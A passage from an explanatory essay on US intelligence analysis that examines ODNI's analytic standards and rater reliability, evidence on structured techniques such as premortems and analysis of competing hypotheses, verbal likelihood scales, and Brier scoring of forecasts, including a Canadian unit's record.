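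Analysts must take training on the standards every year. Agencies could combine it with other training until December 2025, when Congress required a separate course and added instruction on how to report bias or politicisation. Agency heads certify to Congress whether all their analysts have completed the course. These certifications show attendance, the lowest of the four outcome levels. The U.S. Code provision on training expires in December 2027.

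The same 2025 law ended an annual briefing to Congress on what the product reviews had found, but added a yearly survey of staff about analytic objectivity and a list of the products that had drawn complaints. Congress may soon lose some of this information too, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would keep the training but abolish the certificates and the reports on complaints. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that ODNI's acting director announced the cut in July 2026, which could leave fewer people to review products.

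An analyst who thinks a product is biased, politicised or badly reasoned can ask the ombuds for advice or arbitration, and the ombuds can make recommendations or open an inquiry. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures unless they believe these will not keep the matter confidential. ODNI bars the ombuds from holding any other post in the office, to protect the role's neutrality. Confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct or breaches of the law.

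The CIA has its own ombudsman, who surveys staff every year. The latest survey found that significantly more employees were worried about political influence on analysis, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026).

The ombuds's listed powers do not include correcting or withdrawing a product, so others must act on the office's advice. The office also relies on complaints, and analysts who believe a false source, or who all share an assumption, have no reason to complain.

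### Did the standards change practice?

The intelligence writers Mark Lowenthal, James Marchio and John Gentry have argued that the standards added nothing to what analysts were already doing. Lowenthal and Josh Kerbel have criticised the rating of finished products as a relic of a time when agencies thought of analysis as a production line.

Bishop, a research fellow at the US government's National Intelligence University, defends the standards, writing that ratings by ODNI and the agencies have improved steadily and that even many critics consider the standards better than what came before. He considers them necessary but not sufficient for good analysis, and says that using them raises the quality of the weakest work, if not of the best.

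Both sides could be right. If the best analysts already named their assumptions and weighed alternatives, they would have learned nothing from a written rule, but it could still have helped the others. Raising the quality of the weakest papers is valuable to an executive because she often cannot tell whether a good analyst or a weak one wrote the paper she is reading.

The rising ratings, however, are weaker evidence than they sound. Bishop takes them from a 2011 article, published only four years after the first directive. The evaluators were assessing their own organisations' work. Analysts who know the criteria can also learn to satisfy them without reasoning any better, and ODNI has printed tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards for analysts to wear on lanyards. A convincing comparison would have outsiders rate products from before and after 2007 without knowing their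 dates. Even then, the ratings would mean little unless different raters gave the same product similar scores.

### How well raters agree

The SWARM researchers tested this with money from ODNI's own research agency. They recruited 15 people who had, or were studying for, research degrees in the arts or humanities and who had experience marking essays. After two hours of training and practice, each person spent four days rating the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, without discussing them. The reports' writers included junior analysts, people who had answered Facebook advertisements, and the developers of the online platform the writers used. The researchers left out the standard on explaining changes of view because there were no earlier assessments to compare the reports with.

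The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than differences between raters.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 6 | 0.768 | Excellent |
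| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness on a particular report tends to cancel out another's leniency. If a single rater has reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.366, the result is 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the researchers found. The result for three raters is less certain than the label "good" implies, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.80. Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the raters share. If they all favour reports with tidy headings, for example, their scores can agree closely and still be biased.

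Much of the disagreement among raters came from the standard on visual information. Without it, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as if the researchers had doubled the number of raters. An evaluator could drop that standard with little loss to a reader who wants to know whether to believe the argument.

These figures may not hold inside the agencies. Professional evaluators have more practice and may agree more often, but real problems are messier than invented ones that come with all the necessary information. Unlike the raters in the experiment, ODNI's first two raters discuss the product until they agree, which could correct a mistake or let the more forceful rater win. Despite these differences, a single rater's verdict deserves very little trust. Van Gelder finds the results cautiously encouraging for a three-person procedure but says outsiders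 do not know how reliable it is on real products.

### From good ratings to accurate judgments

Consistent ratings are useful only if the standards capture good reasoning. Marcoci and his co-authors, who belonged to the same research group, reported two experiments in 2018 in which the ratings broadly matched assessments that members of the group had made by another method. They concluded that the directive could make intelligence work more precise and accountable if people applied it properly. The results give the standards some support, but the researchers had to assume that members of their own group were expert judges of reasoning.

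The 15 raters in the later experiment were less satisfied. One felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. Another described a report that scored very highly although it did not answer the question. Raters also noticed that a writer who gave a probability with no explanation could score better than one who tried to explain it and made a mistake. Analysts who know this have a reason to leave out explanations that readers need.

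Adding up the scores would make this worse. Eight of the nine standards carry up to three points each, for a maximum of 24. A product that scored zero for logic and full marks for everything else would get 21, or 88 per cent. ODNI's scale does not explain how to calculate a total, and van Gelder does not know whether the office calculates one. He discusses his colleague Mark Burgman's suggestion to set minimum requirements, so that no product could count as excellent unless its logic was excellent. He also points out that a skilled reader can often find a serious fault faster than she can confirm every virtue. An executive's aide with ten minutes could look for an undescribed source, an unstated assumption or a missing alternative.

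The link between good reasoning and accuracy is the least tested part of the case for the standards. One of the nine standards is about accuracy, but evaluators usually cannot know whether a forecast will come true. The scale therefore rates how the judgment is expressed, as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". A plain statement that Norland will close the strait in August could get the top rating even if the strait stays open. In the Melbourne experiment, scores on this item correlated little with scores on the others.

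The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers warned in 2011 that reports that meet the standards may be no more accurate than others. Compliance could do some harm if analysts became so anxious about their ratings that they avoided bold judgments, which the directive tells them not to do. But analysts who have to consider an alternative or name an indicator might catch an error before publication. By late 2026 no published study appears to have compared the ratings of real intelligence products with how their judgments turned out, so it seems to be unknown which effect is larger.

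ODNI is well placed to make that comparison because it has a database of ratings and directs analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an event clearly enough for someone to check later whether they were right. Many of the outcomes for older products are now known, so evaluators could check whether highly rated products had been right more often than low-rated ones on similar subjects. They could also find out which standards made a difference to accuracy, and so which ones an executive should look for first.

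## Structured techniques for weighing evidence

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures, such as listing assumptions or filling in a table, that analysts follow while working out what they think, instead of relying on private judgment alone. Analytic standards apply later, to the content of the finished briefing. US agencies expanded their use of these techniques after the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq's weapons.

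An executive who can't inspect an analyst's intuition can inspect a written procedure. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the best-known technique. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he recommended it for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot review for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) add that readers who can see the reasoning can challenge it with different assumptions or information.

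The techniques are also meant to correct biases, especially confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to explain away the rest. Analysts showed this bias when they dismissed Iraq's account of the aluminium tubes as a cover story. But a procedure that looks rigorous can still produce a wrong answer, and an executive may then trust that answer more than she should. The techniques help her only if they improve the analysts' judgment or if she, or someone working for her, sees the record.

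### Checking assumptions and imagining failure

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgment and question each one. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper whose writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared view. For each assumption, they set out the evidence for and against it, noted gaps, and considered what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it.

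The RAND reviewers thought the paper suited specialists better than a senior reader who wanted a single most likely outcome. They also found little or no evidence on whether individual techniques, including this one, correct the errors they are designed to address.

A premortem tests a plan instead of a judgment about the world. In the usual procedure, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading the reasons out, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's cases, a previously silent team member revealed that software for planning air campaigns would not run efficiently on the laptops used in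 the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Researchers have tested the premortem in a few controlled experiments. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, summarises one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. Their confidence also recovered the most after they suggested improvements.

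Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Confidence fell further after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, people working alone lost about as much confidence as groups did, so an executive without time to call a meeting could try the exercise alone.

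Losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the confidence was too high. Two other experiments came closer to measuring that. In one, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Expert judges found that teams using a premortem identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that simply brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at spotting rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. The other experiment measured how plans turned out, although only in training. In it, 52 army cadets worked in teams on timed field exercises. They committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military method of checking plans, and they took no longer.

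Advocates also cite a less well-supported claim by Klein, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiment he cited found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons. People who imagine their own failure may also tend to blame things they can't control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort, according to *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a research poster. An executive who receives a list of risks from a premortem should therefore check whether it includes mistakes its writers might make.

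### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Heuer's own technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), is for questions with several possible answers. It has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, preferably so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis.
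4. Remove the evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the ratings against each hypothesis, and rank the one with the least against it as the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

The ratings run from 2 for "highly consistent" through 0 for "neutral" to −2 for "highly inconsistent". Analysts fill in the matrix one row at a time, so they have to consider how each item bears on every hypothesis, not only their favourite. A row for Iraq's aluminium tubes, for instance, would have needed ratings for both the rocket and centrifuge hypotheses.

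The fifth step is the most disputed, because analysts count only the negative ratings. Suppose that they have rated five items of evidence like this:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

B ranks first because it has less against it, even though four of the five items fit A better.

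Some invented probabilities show what the analysts have discarded. Suppose that if a hypothesis were true, evidence rated 2 would turn up 90 per cent of the time, and evidence rated 1, 0, −1 and −2 would turn up 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the time respectively. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066, if A is true, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.026, if B is true. The evidence is 2.5 times as likely under A. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, A now has a probability of about 71 per cent, but ACH ranks it second.

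With other figures B could come out ahead, because one piece of strong evidence against a hypothesis can outweigh four that support it. But analysts who count only the negative ratings cannot tell which case applies.

The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can disprove a general theory but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Evidence in intelligence work is seldom that conclusive. If inspectors find nothing at a suspected weapons site, the weapons may not exist or may be somewhere else.

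Analysts can also agree about the evidence and still get different rankings. Suppose two analysts think five items count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. Both give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. One uses −2 freely, so she gives B a total of −6 and ranks A first. The other saves −2 for extreme cases, so he gives B a total of −3 and ranks B first. An executive who saw both matrices would think the analysts disagreed about the facts.

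Finally, ACH has no step for estimating how likely each hypothesis was before the new evidence came in. Analysts can follow all eight steps without considering how often each explanation turns out to be right in similar cases.

### A trial with 50 analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) before the test and to use ACH in it. The others could tackle the problem however they liked and had the training afterwards.

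The problem concerned a man captured in an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about him, such as that he had a job and spoke a certain language, and how common each was in each tribe. They were to assume that a truth serum had kept him from lying. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The correct answers, if the 12 facts are treated as independent, were 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

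| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Analysts who chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

An error of 0.26 means that a typical probability was wrong by 26 percentage points. Random answers would have had an error of 0.33. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate. But it gives no sign that ACH helped them either. Critics of the technique would expect the neglect of population shares.

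ACH helped the analysts recognise which evidence was useful, but this did not lead to better answers. Among the analysts without ACH, those who were better at spotting useful evidence also gave more accurate probabilities, but among those with ACH there was almost no such link. The researchers suggest that working through the matrix row by row draws analysts' attention to the evidence, but the crude adding-up at the end fails to use what they have learned. They had not predicted this result and called for a replication.

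Most of the trained analysts didn't follow the counting rule, so it can't explain all of the errors. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, and 19 used both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The trial therefore shows what happened when an agency taught people ACH and told them to use it, not how well the technique works when applied exactly. The first is more relevant to an executive, because her own analysts will probably take shortcuts too.

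Defenders of ACH can object that real analysts rarely have exact percentages or a guaranteed truth-teller. The researchers replied that they saw no reason why a technique that failed on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. That reply is not entirely convincing, because a matrix might be most useful when analysts have hundreds of reports and can't remember them all, whereas this problem fitted on a page or two. Still, those who recommend the technique have the burden of showing that it works under those conditions.

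### Making the probabilities add up

The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but both groups gave totals far above that. When the researchers asked only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two answers added up to nearly 100 per cent. People often assign more probability in total when a question splits a possibility into several parts. An executive needs no expertise to catch this mistake. If a briefing gives her four scenarios that exclude one another, she can add up their probabilities and see whether the total exceeds 100 per cent.

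Staff can also correct the analysts' probabilities afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120. The researchers' method finds the closest set of figures that adds up to 100, which here means taking 5 points off each. This correction cut the average error of the 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35 per cent. Averaging the 50 corrected answers then brought the error down to 0.09, a total reduction of 61 per cent. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts, so an agency wouldn't need 50 people for every question.

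These improvements are much larger than those from ACH, but the researchers warned against reading too much into the effect of averaging. Averaging random answers reduced error by a comparable amount, even though random answers contain no knowledge to combine.

This happens because random errors cancel out, which leaves an average close to 25 per cent for each tribe. On this problem, that happens to be a fairly good answer, with an error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's even after the correction. A person who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the tribes' population shares would have had an error of 0.095, almost as low as that of the 50 analysts combined. If the correct answer had been 97 per cent for one tribe, an average close to 25 per cent would have done badly.

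The analysts' average did contain some real information, however. Averaging more of the analysts' answers brought the four tribes closer to the right order, while averaging more of the random answers did not. So an agency has good reason to combine several analysts' estimates, but it shouldn't expect to remove 61 per cent of the error every time.

### Law students, table layouts and Dutch analysts

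Maegherman and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case that pointed to a suspect's guilt and let them choose what further questions to ask. Some had learned ACH, while the others had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. The groups also did not differ in how likely they thought it was that he was guilty. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, so this was another weak test of ACH as Heuer designed it.

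The ACH matrix may not have the best layout. In an experiment published in 2024, 161 staff and students at a British university judged pairs of hypotheses. Some saw an ACH-style matrix with the hypotheses in columns, some saw the hypotheses in rows, and some read the same information as text. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, possibly because they could read everything about one hypothesis in a single line. The ACH layout had no such advantage over plain text. Few participants were professionally trained to weigh evidence, and each problem had only two hypotheses, but an agency could easily switch the rows and columns.

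The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets to find out whether they had the bias that ACH is meant to cure. Most did not, as about 66 per cent weighed evidence on both sides. Another 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 per cent relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer's rule requires. The problems also tested whether people changed their minds when some evidence became less credible. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides did, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence alone did. Nine people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and they had chosen that approach themselves. But an executive has reason to worry about a habit that may make analysts less sensitive to doubts about a source.

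### A favourable review and its critics

Coulthart reads the evidence differently. In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, he reviewed research on 12 core techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He reported moderate to strong evidence that three of them work: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a later article, he concluded that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base".

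Critics reply that the early studies of ACH were too small and often measured the wrong thing. Dhami and colleagues point to one with only 24 participants, in which the technique reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of analysis but not in experienced participants, who had been less biased to begin with. In another study every group used a version of ACH, so there was nothing to compare it with. Most early researchers measured bias rather than accuracy. Artner and colleagues mention an exception, a pair of experiments with military analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one but had little effect in the other.

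More recent experiments support the critics. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, addressed one objection to the 50-analyst trial by giving 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability. A later critical review of this experiment and five others concluded that ACH as a whole improves judgments little or not at all and may harm them, although parts of the technique might help. The reviewers advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory. One of the two reviewers had helped run both the 50-analyst trial and the 227-person experiment, so the review is not fully independent.

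The critics still have the better case because their studies use random assignment and problems with known answers. But the evidence that ACH does harm is thin, and a trial with 50 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Coulthart partly agrees with the critics. He found that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, and his own experiment with 21 students suggested the same. This supports keeping the matrix and replacing the rule for adding it up.

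### How much of the procedure reaches the reader

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and one in three said they never used structured techniques. He found no significant link between time pressure and use, although analysts often told the RAND reviewers that the techniques took too long. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had been trained in them and thought them valuable.

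The RAND team searched finished intelligence for traces of the techniques and found them in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Most of these 18 papers presented alternative scenarios. None visibly used ACH. Analysts may have filled in a matrix without mentioning it, but then readers would not have seen the audit trail.

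Papers that used a structured technique considered a broader range of outcomes than papers that did not, most of which assumed that current trends would continue. This breadth would be valuable to an executive who has to prepare for surprises. However, the reviewers relied on their own judgment to compare the papers and did not examine whether the papers had been accurate. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already called for several scenarios.

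Even papers that used a technique did not always show their reasoning. Most of the scenario papers in one sample did not explain how their writers had developed the scenarios, so readers could not tell whether they came from a structured exercise or an expert's hunch. The reviewers also doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes. They suggested that agencies could keep some of these papers internal for other analysts to debate.

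An executive who never sees the matrix can ask which item of evidence, if it proved false, would change the conclusion. For the judgment that Iraq had mobile plants, that item was Curveball's reporting. Heuer's sixth step prepares analysts to answer this question, and the training seems to have made a difference on this step. In the 50-analyst trial, 15 of the 25 analysts with ACH checked how far their conclusion depended on particular items, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

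## Stating likelihoods and scoring them later

In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing a force of Cuban exiles. Among themselves they put the plan's chance of success at about 30 per cent, but their written report said only that it had "a fair chance". President Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed at the Bay of Pigs that April. Friedman, Baker and colleagues give this account in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, citing a 1979 history of the invasion. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". In 1977 he was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

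In the full report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They called the plans for supplying the force "marginal at best" and admitted that they knew its fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. But they also gave a "favorable assessment" of its chances of initial military success, which a hurried reader could easily confuse with the "fair chance of ultimate success" in the next paragraph. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, they were judging an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the port of Trinidad. Kennedy could hardly have mistaken a figure of 30 per cent for encouragement, although it would not have told him everything he needed to know.

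### Seven bands, and a separate word for confidence

US intelligence analysts now have a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. ODNI ties each term in its directive on analytic standards to a range of probabilities:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
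| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should keep to one set of terms. If they mix the two sets, they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. On this scale, the Chiefs would have had to call success "unlikely".

Confidence differs from likelihood: it describes how solid the basis for a judgment is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst might give a coup the same chance, but with low confidence, because she has only one informant in the army. A second informant might move the figure for the coup to 10 or 90 per cent, whereas nothing the executive could learn before the toss would change the figure for the coin. Low confidence therefore gives the executive a reason to wait for more evidence, if the decision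 can be delayed.

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "we have low confidence that a coup is likely" may well conclude that a coup is unlikely. The National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions showed they were confused when assessments combined the two.

Analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. Friedman and colleagues point to the US agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election, whose key judgments used none of the seven likelihood terms. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought this was less likely than the other two agencies did or only thought the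 evidence was weaker.

### What readers think the words mean

A fixed scale helps only if readers know it. In an old CIA survey, analysts and policy officials assigned similar percentages to many expressions of likelihood. The most common answer for "good chance" was 70 per cent in both groups, but for "highly likely" it was 90 per cent among analysts and 80 per cent among policy officials.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested ODNI's terms on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest figures the writers might have had in mind, along with a best estimate. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, someone might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, when the official range is 5 to 20. Together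 the two ranges cover 19 percentage points and share 10, so the overlap is 53 per cent.

People who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32 per cent. When the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the average rose to 66 per cent. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term helped much. In an earlier study of climate reports, participants had opened such a table only about one time in eight.

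The measure exaggerates the confusion. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 per cent has understood it well enough, but her range has only a 40 per cent overlap with the official range of 55 to 80 per cent. Officials who read intelligence every day may also do better than the public. Still, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, analysed forecasts written by and for the Canadian government and found that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the terms. Putting the numbers in brackets takes almost no effort, so an executive could reasonably require it in every briefing.

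### How to score an adviser

When forecasts include numerical probabilities, people can check them against events and build a track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. The method is the same for a person, an office or an AI model.

Such a record can reveal two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. An adviser is well calibrated if events happen about as often as he predicts, so that about 80 per cent of the events he calls 80 per cent likely occur. Discrimination is how well his forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If 30 per cent of border disputes in a region turn violent, an adviser who gives every dispute a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but he has no discrimination and cannot help an executive decide where to send observers.

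The Brier score combines both skills in one number. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

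An adviser who always says 80 per cent and is right eight times in ten scores 0.2², or 0.04, when he is right and 0.8², or 0.64, when he is wrong. His average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is much better than the 0.25 that a person who knew nothing would score by saying 50 per cent every time. If he were right only six times in ten, his average would be 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than 0.25, even though his predictions came true more often than not.

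The score also gives advisers a reason to be honest. If an adviser believes an event has an 80 per cent chance but says 100 per cent to sound decisive, he can expect a worse score, 0.20 instead of 0.16.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not. For the border disputes it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is also the score of the adviser who always says 30 per cent. A better adviser might give half the disputes a 10 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent. If both forecasts match the actual rates, his discrimination is 0.04 and his score falls to 0.17.

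Some questions are more uncertain than others, so an executive should not compare the scores of advisers who answered different questions. For example, anyone can get an excellent score by predicting every week that Switzerland will not be invaded.

### How many forecasts it takes

A few correct forecasts say very little about how reliable an adviser is. Suppose two advisers give every forecast a likelihood of 80 per cent, but one is right eight times in ten and the other six times in ten. Over 25 forecasts, the better adviser would be right about 20 times on average and the weaker one about 15. Luck will typically move each total by two or three in either direction.

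If she trusts anyone who gets at least 18 right, she will wrongly reject the better adviser about 11 per cent of the time and wrongly accept the weaker one about 15 per cent of the time, which is tolerable for many purposes. After only ten forecasts, with a pass mark of seven, she would accept the weaker adviser 38 per cent of the time. She would need around 100 forecasts to tell an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time from one who is right 70 per cent of the time with error rates similar to those in the first case.

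These calculations assume that the events are independent. If 25 forecasts all depend on whether one president stays in power, they provide little more evidence than a single forecast. An adviser who makes one checkable forecast every two weeks would need about a year to reach 25, and by then he or the executive may have changed jobs. Scoring an office will therefore often be more practical than scoring a person.

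### What rounding costs

Some intelligence experts doubt that numbers add anything to words. Lowenthal asked what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, beyond the analyst's greater conviction. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise figures because they would "imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament held from 2011 to 2015. In it, 1,832 volunteers gave numerical answers to 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They tried ODNI's seven bands, seven equal bands, three bands for low, moderate and high confidence, and two bands for phrases such as "we judge", which show only that the writer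 thinks something is probably true.

| Rounding | All forecasters | Trained teams | Top forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven bands | 0.7% worse | 0.8% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 3.3% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three bands | 11.8% worse | 17.8% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two bands | 31.4% worse | 48.6% worse | 562.0% worse |

If the extra detail had been meaningless, rounding would have done no harm, and might even have helped by moderating forecasts that were too extreme. The harm it did therefore answers Lowenthal's question, at least for forecasts of this kind. But for most people the loss from using ODNI's own bands was tiny. It was 0.7 per cent of the average score of 0.153, or about 0.001, which no executive would notice.

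The top forecasters' percentage losses are enormous partly because their original errors were so small. If a forecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance and it does not happen, her squared error is 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 3 per cent, the middle of ODNI's lowest band, raises the error to 0.0009, which is 800 per cent worse, but the two forecasts would seldom lead to different decisions. On the median question, rounding to two bands made the top forecasters' scores 142 per cent worse, which is still a serious loss.

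The researchers also had to assume that readers would take each word to mean the middle of its band. Wintle's readers often did not, so words probably lose more information in practice than in this calculation. The best reason to print numbers beside ODNI's terms is to prevent misreading, and the extra precision is a small added benefit. The case against using "high confidence" or "we judge" in place of a likelihood is much stronger.

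### Forecasts from real intelligence reports

Few intelligence organisations score their forecasts, but the work of one Canadian government unit can be scored. Between 2005 and 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic intelligence unit gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts in internal drafts. Outside experts then worked out which of the forecast events had happened. Mandel and Barnes analysed 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes.

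The Canadian analysts were very accurate, putting 94 per cent of their forecasts on the correct side of 50 per cent and achieving a Brier score of 0.074. Uncertainty was 0.240, discrimination 0.182 and calibration error 0.016. The forecasts accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes (discrimination divided by uncertainty). The best political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock accounted for about 20 per cent, although they answered different questions. The Canadian analysts also made few forecasts in the cautious range between 40 and 60 per cent. Senior analysts scored better than junior ones on discrimination.

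The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had said, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Their underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts grow cautious when they have to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers.

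A consistent fault is easy to correct. The researchers made each forecast f more extreme with the formula

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

and found that a value of 2.2 for a worked best. This turns 75 per cent into about 92 per cent and leaves 50 per cent unchanged. The average gap between the forecasts and perfect calibration fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version, which used only the figures on the office's existing scale, reduced it to 4.6.

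The gain for a reader is smaller than these figures imply. Calibration error made up only 0.016 of the original Brier score, so removing nearly all of it could not improve the score by more than that. The researchers also chose the strength of the correction using the same forecasts on which they measured the gain, so it might work less well on new ones. The simpler version also turns every 90 per cent into 100, and an executive who hears that something is certain may stop preparing for the alternative. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

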